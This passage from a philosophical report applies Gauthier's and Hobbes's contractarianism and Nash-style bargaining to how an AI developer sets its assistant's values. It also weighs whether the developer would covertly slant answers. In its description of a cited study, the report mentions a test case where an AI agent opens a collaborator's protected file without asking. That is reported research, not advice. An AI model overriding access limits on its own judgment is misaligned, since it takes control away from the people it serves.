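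Big has a good reason to refuse the fairer agreement, because it offers him 13.5 and he already gets 14 by beating Little. If Little insists on it, the beatings continue. Gauthier answered that in such cases Little should acquiesce in worse terms. He distinguished this acquiescence from the full compliance that people owe to a fair agreement. But then the proviso has not protected Little from the stronger party.

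Little might try to change Big's mind by committing never to cooperate on terms that reward the beatings, but Big can commit never to cooperate on terms that ignore them. Each does better if his own commitment comes first, so a defense of the proviso must give some further reason why both should prefer Little's commitment.

The proviso can also give strange results. Suppose two people damage the island's soil, and it would have grown 20 units if Big had been alone. Big's 14 units are then less than he would have had without Little. The beatings only reduce his loss, so the proviso appears to allow them. A developer that has lost half its customers to a new rival could use the same excuse for sabotaging the rival's product.

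### Whether a moral rule comes first

Without a proviso, the terms of an agreement reflect threat advantage, which Rawls warned against. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls said a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including threat advantage, political power, wealth and native endowments. Gauthier's proviso removes much less, since it leaves native endowments alone and removes wealth only if people gained it by making others worse off.

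A proviso seems to introduce a moral rule before the agreement that was supposed to produce it. Lehning raises this objection to Gauthier's rights, which are the starting point for agreement rather than its outcome, and suggests that people should first agree on their rights and then on how to divide the gains. But the first agreement would also need a no-agreement point, and people would face the same choice between strength and fairness in setting it.

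Chiotis defends Gauthier by arguing that rational people accept the proviso as a moral constraint for their own benefit, because an agreement without it would be unstable. A moral anti-realist can accept this argument, but it makes the case for the proviso only as strong as the claim about stability. Gauthier called cooperation without the proviso unstable, but conceded that ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology can help it persist. Any of these could last longer than a company's planning horizon. A developer therefore has a self-interested reason to respect the proviso when the people it has wronged will later be able to break the agreement, and much less of one when they won't.

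### What a developer brings to the bargain

A developer's position depends on data, talent, capital and law that other people largely supplied. In Hobbes's state of nature, the developer could not securely own any of this. The natural distribution and the proviso differ on which of the developer's advantages count in setting what happens if no agreement is reached.

| Advantage | Natural distribution | Lockean proviso |
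|---|---|---|
| The founders' talent and better engineering | Counts | Counts |
| Skilled staff | Counts while they stay | Counts if they are free to leave |
| Money from willing investors | Counts if the developer can protect it | Counts |
| Text that other people wrote | Counts if the developer can keep using it | Counts once the developer makes good any losses it caused the writers |
| Customers won by lying about a rival | Counts | Does not count |
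| A threat that would be costly to carry out | Does not count, unless the developer has bound itself to act on it | Does not count |
| Ownership that courts enforce | Counts only as far as the developer could defend it without courts | Counts if private ownership benefits everyone |

Data is the hardest case. Suppose a developer trains its assistant on a woman's cookbook, and she loses $2,000 a year because people get her recipes from the assistant. She would have charged $5,000 for a licence. Lehning explains that Gauthier's proviso requires full compensation, which leaves a person with no net loss, but not market compensation, which here would be the licence fee. The developer would therefore owe her $2,000, or nothing if her sales had held up. A rival cook who took $2,000 of her sales by writing a better book would owe her nothing, because he would have done at least as well if she had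 never existed.

The developer could use the same defence and argue that it has gained nothing from her in particular, because its assistant would work just as well if her cookbook had never existed. It could say this to every writer in turn, although it would have no assistant if none of their work existed. Gauthier worded the proviso for one person's dealings with another, which favours the developer here. The developer's no-agreement point is close to zero if it is measured against all the writers together. Writers who negotiate through a single organisation can make that comparison matter, because they can withhold their future work together.

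Talent and capital raise fewer problems if people supplied them willingly. Taxpayers may have paid for an engineer's education, but the developer does not make them worse off by hiring her. If an investor's money came from fraud, however, the developer now holds what someone gained by making others worse off. Gauthier's rule would discount that money, but someone would have to trace where it came from. The natural distribution avoids this problem because it does not depend on how people acquired what they have.

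Law makes the largest difference. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year while courts protect its contracts, computers and models, but would keep only 30 if it had to pay for its own guards and anyone could copy its work. If no agreement means a world without law, 70 of the 100 depends on the government and the public that obeys its laws, so they could demand a lot in return.

Users who object to the assistant's answers on abortion cannot make that demand. If their talks with the developer fail, the courts will still protect the developer's property, and the developer will lose only their business. For a prudential argument, the no-agreement point must be something that would happen or that somebody could bring about. A government could withdraw some of the law's protection, but it may also face limits. A US court has distinguished between refusing to buy from an AI company and punishing it.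 The proviso draws a similar line between failing to improve someone's position and worsening it.

In the bargain over 10 units, the developer had a fallback of 6 and received 8. If 2 of those 6 came from lying about a rival, the proviso reduces its fallback to 4, and the split becomes 7 and 3. Under Hobbes's equality, the split would have been 5 and 5. A self-interested developer prefers 8 to 7, so it needs a reason to think it couldn't keep the extra unit, such as the chance that a regulator would discover the lie.

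The proviso can also apply directly to a value setting. Suppose an advertiser pays for an assistant that spreads contempt for a minority, and employers then turn away members of that minority. The developer profits by leaving them worse off than they would be if the developer did not exist. That breaks the proviso, at least if the developer means to cooperate with them. An assistant that openly argues for its founders' view on abortion may not break it. Users who dislike the slant but find the assistant useful for other things are still better off than they would be without it, so the developer has only failed to give them something better.

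## Calculating the terms

So far the calculations have split the gains from agreement equally. An equal split is one of several rules economists and philosophers have proposed, and the choice of rule can determine how often an assistant argues for its founders' views.

### A bargain over 100 answers

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could reach together and the no-agreement point. Suppose a developer and the public bargain over how an assistant answers questions about abortion. In every 100 answers, the developer gets one point for each that argues for the founders' view, and the public gets one for each that gives both sides. If they cannot agree, a long court fight leaves each side with 20 points, which is the no-agreement point.

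Let *x* be the developer's points and *y* the public's. Every agreement with *x* + *y* = 100 lies on the frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Economists call such outcomes Pareto-optimal. As before, *d* and *u* are what the developer and the public get without an agreement, so both are 20 here.

The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains:

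(*x* − *d*) × (*y* − *u*)

At 60 and 40, the gains are 40 and 20, and their product is 800. At 50 and 50, each side gains 30 and the product is 900, the highest possible. When the frontier is a straight line along which one side gains exactly what the other loses, the Nash solution is the same as the equal split used earlier.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

1. The parties leave no gains unclaimed.
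2. Changing the units in which one party measures its payoffs does not change the agreement.
3. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same amount. This is the symmetry condition.
4. If an option that the parties would not have chosen becomes unavailable, they still choose the same agreement.

Because of the second condition, the Nash solution may not produce the largest total, which is the utilitarian aim. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give the example of ten tokens that are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The Nash solution gives them five tokens each, for a total of $15. Likewise, founders who care twice as much about everything at stake do not get a larger share of the answers.

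Under an even split, the assistant argues for its founders' view in 50 answers out of 100, so it is not neutral. The split also gives people unequal weight, because a handful of founders count for as much as the whole public.

### Measuring concessions

Gauthier's 1986 rule, minimax relative concession, starts from what each side could hope for. Let *D* be the most the developer could get without leaving the public worse off than it would be with no agreement. That is 80 here, because the public must keep its 20. Let *U* be the corresponding figure for the public, which is also 80. The two sides cannot both have 80, so at least one must concede something. A side's relative concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up:

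Developer: (*D* − *x*)/(*D* − *d*)

Public: (*U* − *y*)/(*U* − *u*)

The rule selects the agreement at which the larger of these two fractions is as small as possible. At 60 and 40, the developer concedes 20/60, or a third, and the public concedes 40/60, or two thirds. At 50 and 50, each concedes half, and any other division on the frontier makes one side concede more than half. Gauthier thought bargainers would accept a concession if it was reasonable compared with the concessions others were making. With two parties, his rule gives the same answer as a solution the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975.

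### A case where the rules disagree

In the 100-answer example, the two sides can only trade answers one for one. Real disputes often allow better compromises. Suppose that both sides get nothing without an agreement, and that they are considering these settings:

| Value setting | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant argues for the founders' view with everyone | 100 | 0 |
| The assistant gives both sides, and argues for the founders' view only if a user asks | 60 | 80 |
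| A public panel writes the answers at the developer's expense | 0 | 100 |

The 60 means that the founders are indifferent between the opt-in setting for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of their favourite setting and a 40 percent chance of no agreement. The two sides can mix settings by using different ones in different conversations, so the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) through (60, 80) to (100, 0).

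The Nash solution is the opt-in setting, where the product of the payoffs is 60 × 80 = 4,800. At that point the developer concedes 40 percent of its possible gain and the public 20 percent, so Gauthier's rule moves the agreement in the developer's favour. Between (60, 80) and (100, 0), the public's payoff is 200 − 2*x*, where *x* is the developer's payoff. Both sides concede the same share when their payoffs are equal, so 200 − 2*x* = *x*, and each gets about 66.7.

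| Agreement | Product of gains | Developer's concession | Public's concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 80) | 4,800 | 40% | 20% |
| (66.7, 66.7) | about 4,444 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| (80, 40) | 3,200 | 20% | 60% |

To give each side 66.7, the assistant would use the opt-in setting in five sixths of conversations and argue for the founders' view with everyone in the other sixth. Compared with using the opt-in setting in every conversation, this equal division makes the assistant less neutral and takes 13.3 points from the public to give the developer 6.7.

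The fourth of Nash's conditions explains the difference. Suppose a new law bans the assistant from arguing for the founders' view unless a user asks. The Nash solution is still the opt-in setting. Under Gauthier's rule, the most the developer can get falls from 100 to 60, and the agreement gives the developer 50 and the public about 83.3. The developer does worse than it would under the opt-in setting, which the law still allows. A developer that expected to bargain under Gauthier's rule would therefore have a reason to lobby against the ban, even if it never planned to have the assistant argue for the founders' view unasked.

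The gap between the two answers may not matter much. Nalebuff (2019) looked for a solution that stays the same whether negotiators see themselves as gaining over no agreement or as giving up part of an ideal. Nash's conditions fail that test, so Nalebuff restricted the fourth condition. He then measured each side's payoff on a scale from no agreement to its best possible outcome, and found that any solution that passes the test must lie between the one with the largest total and the one with the largest equal gain. Here, those are (60, 80) and (66.7, 66.7). The founders' view would then come up unprompted in at most a sixth of conversations.

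All of these answers depend on the parties honestly reporting how much they value each setting. If the founders pretended that the opt-in setting was worth only 40 to them, the Nash solution would have the assistant argue with everyone in a sixth of conversations instead of none. Under Gauthier's rule, the proportion would rise from a sixth to two sevenths. Gauthier avoided this problem by assuming that the parties are fully informed, but the public can't directly check what the settings are worth to the founders.

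### Gauthier's 2013 revision

In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain between people who each try to get as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism, he now described the parties as rational cooperators who seek a Pareto-optimal outcome, which wastes none of the benefits of cooperation. He meant to change the account of what it is rational for self-interested people to do, not to give them a new motive besides self-interest.

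His new rule, maximin proportionate gain, works as follows:

1. Find each party's cooperative minimum, its payoff when it receives none of the benefits of cooperation.
2. Find its cooperative maximum, its payoff when it receives all of them.
3. Subtract the minimum from the maximum to get its potential gain.
4. For each possible agreement, subtract the minimum from the party's payoff to get its actual gain.
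5. Divide the actual gain by the potential gain to get its proportionate gain.
6. Choose the agreement whose smallest proportionate gain is largest.

At (60, 80), the developer's proportionate gain is 60/100 = 0.6 and the public's is 0.8, so the smaller gain is 0.6. At (66.7, 66.7), both gains are about 0.67, so the rule selects that agreement. In the 100-answer example, the rule gives each side 50, a proportionate gain of 30/60 = 0.5.

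These are the same answers as before. If the cooperative minimum is the no-agreement payoff, the developer's proportionate gain is (*x* − *d*)/(*D* − *d*), which is one minus its relative concession. Maximizing the smallest proportionate gain is then the same as minimizing the largest relative concession. Koons (1994) had already described Gauthier's earlier theory as maximizing the minimum relative benefit.

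The reason for following the rule has changed, and the new reason does not seem strong enough. An outcome of 100 for the developer and 0 for the public is also Pareto-optimal, since the public can gain only if the developer loses. So a developer who dislikes waste could still take everything. The developer needs some further reason to care about the smallest proportionate gain, and a founder who did not already care about fairness could ask what that reason is.

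### The dispute over symmetry

Every rule gives each side 50 in the 100-answer example because every rule includes symmetry. Swapping the labels "developer" and "public" would leave all the numbers unchanged, so the two sides must gain the same amount. The theorist has required impartiality between them, but a contractarian needs to show that rational, self-interested parties would require it too.

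John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint on bargains and does not follow from rationality, so theorists who want to derive justice from rationality alone cannot simply assume it. His criticism applies both to Gauthier's rule and to theories that use the Nash solution.

A simple game illustrates the problem. The developer and the public each write down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets its demand. Otherwise each gets 20. If the developer expects the public to demand 32, it does best to demand 68, and if the public expects the developer to demand 68, it does best to demand 32. The same is true of 50 and 50, and of every other pair that adds up to 100 and leaves both sides with at least 20. Each side can work out the best response to the demand it expects, but can't work out which demand to expect in the same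 way. If everyone is used to companies writing their own rules, both sides may expect 68 and 32 and demand those amounts without either making a mistake.

Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, defends symmetry by deriving it without moral assumptions. Her defence depends on a particular understanding of the contractarian question of what a group of rational agents would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society. If she is right, contractarians can keep their impartial result without presupposing morality.

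The developer, however, wants to know what it can get from this public, this year, with the lawyers and lobbyists it has. Even if rational agents designing a society would divide the gains evenly, a developer that can get 68 points needs a reason to act as if it were designing one. Gauthier answers that people will not reliably keep unfair terms, so the case for symmetry depends partly on whether the parties would keep the agreement.

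An even split can also come from self-interest within the negotiation. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two sides towards an even split. An anti-realist can accept that explanation, but the model gives an even split only when the two sides have equal bargaining strength.

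### Unequal bargaining strength

The weighted Nash solution drops symmetry and gives the developer a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The public's weight is 1 − *w*, and the parties choose the agreement that maximizes:

(*x* − *d*)^*w* × (*y* − *u*)^(1 − *w*)

A weight of 0.5 gives the ordinary Nash solution. In the 100-answer example, the developer gets its 20 points plus a share *w* of the 60 points that agreement adds. With a weight of 0.8, it gets 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, and the public gets 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32. The assistant would then argue for the founders' view in 68 answers out of 100.

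A bargaining weight inferred from the result can't explain that result. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested a way to calculate it in advance in a 1982 model where the parties take turns making offers and the deal loses value to them as they wait. When the offers follow one another quickly, a party's weight is about equal to the other side's rate of loss divided by the sum of both rates. A company with cash in the bank can therefore hold out for better terms against a campaign group that has to raise money every year. If each month of delay reduces the deal's value by 4 percent for the public and 1 percent for the developer, the developer's weight is about 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

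Bargaining weights are separate from fallbacks. A developer with a poor fallback can still get most of the gains because it is patient. Removing unfair advantages from the fallbacks, as Gauthier's proviso does, would therefore not be enough to produce an equal split.

A good compromise can protect the weaker side. In the example with the opt-in setting, any weight for the developer between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the same agreement, (60, 80). A developer with a weight of 0.6 gains nothing by pushing for more, because each extra point would take two from the public. With a weight of 0.8, it does push for more, and gets 80 points to the public's 40 by having the assistant argue with everyone in half of all conversations. A developer and its critics could therefore make their agreement less sensitive to moderate differences in strength by looking for settings like the opt-in one.

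Michael Moehler proposed another kind of protection, a "stabilized" Nash solution that meets each party's basic needs first and uses relative bargaining power only to divide the rest. Suppose the public needs 40 points before it will cooperate reliably, and the developer's 20 covers its own needs. That leaves 40 of the 100 points to bargain over. If the developer's bargaining weight is 0.8, it gets 20 + 32 = 52 and the public gets 40 + 8 = 48. A developer might apply this when setting an AI's values by promising accurate information about how to vote, whatever it negotiates about political opinions.

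Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015) describes Moehler's defence of the solution against Edward McClennen, who rejected the usual view that rational bargainers maximize their own expected utility. McClennen argued that fully rational people would choose the most egalitarian Pareto-optimal outcome. In the example with the opt-in setting, each party would get 66.7, as under Gauthier's rule.

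The formulas also depend on the number of parties. In the 100-answer example, suppose the public consists of nine separate groups whose fallbacks add up to 20. The ordinary Nash solution divides the 60 points of gain equally among ten parties, so the developer gets 20 + 6 = 26 and the nine groups together get 74. The groups would lose 24 points by forming a single organisation. Real campaigners usually find that uniting makes them stronger. The result is different here because, under the formula, any party can block the whole agreement. A small group of users can't do that in practice, because the developer would make a deal with the other eight.

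### Simulated bargaining in AI systems

Some AI researchers want AI systems to use rules like these when deciding how to treat people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Real negotiation is slow, so the system would choose among faster methods. It might simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on.

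They call this contractualism, but self-interested agents join the contract they describe because it leaves them better off than their best outside option. That is closer to contractarianism as this report uses the term. However, they also require the agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

One way to make the idea precise is to measure the benefit of an arrangement by the product of everyone's gains, as Nash did. The system then chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. Suppose following a rule gives an expected product of 40 with a penalty of 1, and simulating a negotiation gives 48 with a penalty of 12. The rule scores 39 and the simulation scores 36, so the system follows the rule.

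Unlike the Nash solution, this calculation depends on the units used to measure each person's payoffs. If one person's payoffs are measured in units half as large, both products double but the costs stay the same. Simulation now scores higher, 84 to 79, although nothing about the people has changed. Someone therefore has to decide how one person's points compare with another's before the system can choose a method. Nash's second condition was meant to make that comparison unnecessary. Multiplying gains also causes a problem when an arrangement affects many people. If just one of a million users gains nothing from a value setting, the product is zero, the same as if there were no agreement.

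To test the approach, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot reach the collaborator to ask. Half the cases were easy, because following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. The researchers prompted four models in four ways: to make a simple judgment, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, and to choose between rules and simulation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

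Simulated bargaining gave nearly perfect answers on both easy and hard cases but produced the most text. Rules required little text and worked on the easy cases, but did badly on the hard ones. Models that chose their own method mostly used rules for easy cases and simulation for hard ones, and fell between the two in accuracy and amount of text. Choosing a method helped the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

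The near-perfect score shows that models can follow instructions to reason about mutual benefit and reach the conclusions the researchers expected, but not that the people in the cases would have agreed. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, using the ideal contractualist solution as the standard.

A simulated negotiation can also copy the inequalities of a real one. If the model measures each person's gains against what they would get without an agreement, someone with a poor fallback does badly in the simulation too. If the system skips the negotiation and adds up effects on people's welfare, the researchers suggest counting everyone equally as a reasonable default. That would be impartial, but they do not derive it from a bargain.

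### Whether people think bargained terms are fair

In the psychology article that contains the token example, Levine and colleagues also use bargaining to explain human moral judgment. They argue that people judge right and wrong partly by using mental shortcuts to work out what everyone would agree to. They cite experiments in which people who worked together divided the proceeds roughly as the Nash solution predicts and considered the result fair. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes commentaries alongside its main articles, carried 27 on this one, and several that appeared in June 2026 attacked the link between bargaining and morality.

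Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about the morality of two "rational" scenarios. More than 80 percent judged the Nash outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. The commentary refers to both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, which are different ideas. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Two developers that both slant their assistants in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, but their outcome is not a Nash bargaining solution, because both would do better if both stayed neutral. A finding that people condemn an equilibrium would therefore not be evidence against the bargaining solution. Two scenarios are also too few to show how people judge bargained terms in general.

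*Hard bargains and even splits*, a much larger study, found nearly the opposite. It asked 6,304 people in nine countries for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two other people. When the split required an agreement, most people thought the party with more bargaining power should get more, and the study could predict the judgments with considerable precision. When one person was giving the money away, people preferred an equal split or one that favoured the disadvantaged party.

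This matters to a developer even if there are no moral facts, because people who think a setting is unfair are more likely to leave or complain. If the public sees a value setting as the result of a negotiation, it may accept that the developer got 68 points. But most users have never negotiated with an AI company and receive a setting as the company's own decision, so they may judge it by the standard for gifts and expect it to favour people with less power. The study was about money, so this is only a guess about how people would judge an assistant's answers.

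Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, accuse the psychology article of confusing contractarianism with contractualism. They argue that explaining how people judge dealings between unequal parties requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Gabriel and Franklin, who both worked on the AI proposal, are more sympathetic. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, they suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would probably produce more impartial value settings than a simulated contest of strength, but founders who do not care about fairness would have no obvious reason to adopt it.

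In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) raise a practical problem for anyone who tries to work out an agreement without the other side. Research on negotiation shows that people think their own arguments are stronger and their own demands fairer than they really are, and that they expect more agreement from others than they get. They often still misunderstand the other side after negotiating. People also tend to think of themselves as objective, which makes the error harder to notice. The other side may therefore reject a proposal that seemed fair to the person who imagined it.

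In the 100-answer example, suppose the developer's staff and the public's representatives each honestly believe that a fair agreement would give their own side 60 points. Their demands add up to 120, and if neither gives way, each side ends up with 20. A developer that uses its own staff to simulate the public's response has little protection against this mistake. It could instead ask real critics, or pay them to look for settings they would refuse.

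Asking them may have a second benefit. Mullen and Bauman point out that people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject when they think the procedure was fair. They list the usual marks of a fair procedure: it is unbiased, consistent and accurate, people can correct its mistakes, and those affected have a say. A developer might therefore give up less by publishing its rules, hearing objections and correcting errors than by giving the public more of the answers it wants. A self-interested developer could also hold hearings that change nothing, as long as people believed the hearings were fair.

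## Checking that the developer would keep the agreement

Suppose the developer and the public settle on the opt-in setting, where the assistant argues for the company's founders' view on abortion only if a user asks. Legislators then drop a bill that would have regulated political answers. The founders could now have the assistant favor their view in a few answers where nobody is likely to notice. If that is in their interest, the public gave up the bill for very little, and it has no reason to make another agreement.

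### Hobbes's Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave the argument for cheating to a character he called the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants and call breaking them unjust. But he thinks everyone has to look after his own good, so he asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. His main case is a breach, such as seizing a kingdom, that is so profitable that the cheat no longer has to fear other people's power.

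Hobbes thought a covenant was invalid if neither side had done its part and nobody could force them to, because each would have reason to fear that the other would cheat. The Foole's question arises when the other side has already performed, or when some power can make him perform. The developer faces this question once the legislators have dropped their bill.

Hobbes's first answer was that cheats risk exclusion. Nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. A man who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive people who help him, so others will accept him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on that. Even if he gets away with it, his decision wasn't sensible, because it succeeded only by luck.

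Whether a developer gains by keeping the agreement depends on how soon others would find out that it had cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer got 3 when both assistants stayed neutral, 5 when only its own assistant tilted, and 1 when both did. Suppose these are monthly payoffs and the developer plans 18 months ahead. It gets 54 by keeping the agreement. If it cheats and its rival finds out after three months and retaliates, it gets 5 a month for three months and 1 a month for the other 15, a total of 30. If its rival takes a year to find out, it gets 66. The developer therefore does better by cheating if it can hide this for more than nine months.

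Hobbes wrote as if people who break agreements reveal themselves, even though his Foole speaks "in his heart" and only sometimes aloud. A developer could likewise break the agreement by slanting its assistant without telling anyone.

Hobbes's other answer was that people will keep covenants if a sovereign can punish them by more than they expect to gain from a breach. The punishment has to be larger still if they might escape it. If slanting the AI's answers would earn the developer $10 million and it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million. A court must also be able to tell a slanted answer from a fair one, so punishment also depends on someone detecting the breach.

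Hobbes replied to the Foole's example of the kingdom that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This reply is less reassuring when applied to a developer with a good chance of winning a race to build the strongest AI.

### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier wanted an answer that did not need a sovereign. He distinguished straightforward maximizers from constrained maximizers. Straightforward maximizers do whatever benefits them most at each choice, given what others do. Constrained maximizers keep fair agreements with people who are disposed to keep them too, even when they would gain more by cheating. With everyone else, they act as straightforward maximizers do, so they don't let known cheats exploit them.

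A company that keeps its promises only to protect its reputation is, in Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximizer, and it will cheat when it is sure nobody will notice. Gauthier insisted that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

A disposition to keep agreements benefits the person who has it because it affects whom others will deal with. Cheats would find no one to cheat if everyone could see people's dispositions, but would prosper at the expense of honest people if nobody could. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, recounts that Gauthier's early version of the argument assumed perfect visibility until Derek Parfit pointed out the assumption. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier assumed instead that people are translucent, meaning that others can identify their disposition fairly accurately but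 not with certainty.

### How translucent people have to be

In chapter 6 of that book, Gauthier worked out when the disposition pays. Suppose two people meet and could cooperate. Cheating a partner who cooperates is worth 1, mutual cooperation is worth *u*₂, no cooperation is worth *u*₁, and being cheated is worth 0. Cooperation is worth more than no cooperation but less than successful cheating. The result depends on three probabilities:

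- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise the cheat, while the cheat recognises them and exploits them.
- *r* is the chance that a person picked at random is a constrained maximizer.

A constrained maximizer can expect *u*₁, plus the gain from meeting and recognising another constrained maximizer, minus the loss from trusting a cheat:

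*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁

A straightforward maximizer can expect *u*₁ plus the gain from finding someone to exploit:

*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁)

The first amount is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what cooperators gain. The second reflects the danger of meeting a cheat, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

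Suppose *u*₁ is 1/3, *u*₂ is 2/3, and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6, the payoffs are:

| *q* | *p*/*q* | Constrained maximizer | Straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.383 | 0.433 |

The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, but only about 2.1 if nine tenths are. An honest developer therefore needs outsiders to recognise honesty very reliably if most of the industry cheats, but can prosper despite their frequent mistakes if most of it is honest.

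The formula takes *r* as given, which is a problem if everyone is choosing a disposition at once. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and still found it defective. He argued that it may apply only to one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This is close to the situation of a developer dealing with millions of users who have settled habits, but not of one dealing with four rivals who are each deciding whether to become trustworthy.

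### Whether it is rational to act on the disposition

Even if the formula holds, it shows only that the disposition is worth having. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier went further. He argued that people should accept a theory that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements, because they do better if they accept it, and he concluded that it is also the correct theory of rational conduct. The last step is doubtful, because a belief can be useful without being true. For example, a negotiator may get a better price if she sincerely but wrongly believes that another buyer is about to call.

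*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) extends the point to a case where one party acts after the other. Once a constrained maximizer's disposition has persuaded the other party to cooperate first, the constrained maximizer would do better to drop it and cheat. Gauthier defends cooperating by arguing that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. But a person who applies the same test again at this stage will adopt the disposition to cheat, and cheating will then count as rational. The founders could reason this way as soon as the legislators have dropped the bill.

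To stop this, the disposition has to be permanent. MacIntosh considers two things it might then be:

1. It might be a mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes people keep agreements whatever they want at the time. Their conduct is then predictable, but MacIntosh thinks that it is neither voluntary nor rational.
2. It might be a new preference for keeping faith with others who have the same preference, strong enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. People then keep their agreements because they want to, but they are no longer holding back from what they want.

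MacIntosh favours the second reading, although it means giving up Gauthier's claim that morality constrains people. That reading also suits a company better, because a developer can hire and promote people who would hate to break a published promise, much as Gauthier expected upbringing to make people feel guilty about cheating. But a company can lose that preference faster than a person can, because new owners can replace the people who hold it.

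The legislators need to know whether the founders can still back out of the promise, which doesn't require settling whether keeping it would be rational in Gauthier's sense. The philosophical objection that keeping it would be irrational matters to them mainly because someone inside the company will eventually make the same argument.

### Hampton's dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism, Jean Hampton raised a related difficulty about Hobbes by asking why people in the state of nature fight. If they fight out of greed and fear, they will still be greedy and afraid after they make the contract, and will break it. If they fight because each has calculated that breaking agreements is in their interest, they will break the contract for the same reason.

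The founders may also have reasons to break the agreement. They may want to slant the assistant because they feel strongly about abortion, or because slanting it benefits them when rivals stay neutral. Signing an agreement does not remove either motive.

Gauthier replied that people can retrain themselves to become constrained maximizers, provided they are among others who have done so. Many commentators doubt this. Michael Moehler argues that Gauthier's reply builds morality into the account of practical reason, which traditional contractarians cannot do. Founders with no prior moral commitments could ask why they should accept an account of reason that already contains some.

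Hampton also thought that people who valued cooperation only for its benefits would probably fail to keep their agreements unless they had some natural inclination towards morality. Many people have such an inclination, including some of a developer's staff. It is harder to know how much those staff would influence a decision worth a lot of money.

Uzan-Milofsky says that Gauthier later came to think a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each party does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate, as in the milder case described earlier, where users leave a slanted assistant. Hampton's dilemma has less force in this game. Two calculating developers may fail to cooperate while each doubts the other, but they have no reason to cheat once something removes the doubt. Which game a real developer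 is playing depends on how many users would notice a slant and leave.

### Whether appearing trustworthy is enough

A straightforward maximizer would most like to cheat while others think it honest. Chiotis notes that someone may pretend to be disposed to cooperate, and that Gauthier relied on translucency to deal with this. Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that when people are translucent, others are more likely to take you for a constrained maximizer if you really are one, and being taken for one gives you more chances to cooperate.

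This works only if the difference is large enough to pass the test in the formula. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says little about whether people have this skill at spotting dispositions or how they would develop it. Gauthier did argue that people have reason to improve it, since constrained maximizers do better as they get better at telling each other from cheats, but cheats also have a reason to get better at hiding their dispositions.

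A large company's intentions may be easier to discover than one person's. A founder can keep a bad intention to himself, but to slant an assistant used by millions, he would probably need engineers to prepare the training data and others to keep quiet about the results, and any of them could talk. He could reduce that risk by giving the job to a few loyal people.

Chiotis proposes to base cooperation on the conventions that people develop when they deal with one another repeatedly. These conventions make cooperation rational and also spread information about who has cheated. This may suit developers better than Gauthier's theory, because they deal with the same customers and regulators for years. But it has the same weakness as Hobbes's first answer, because the developer can still gain from a slant that stays secret long enough.

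### Whether anyone would exclude a cheat

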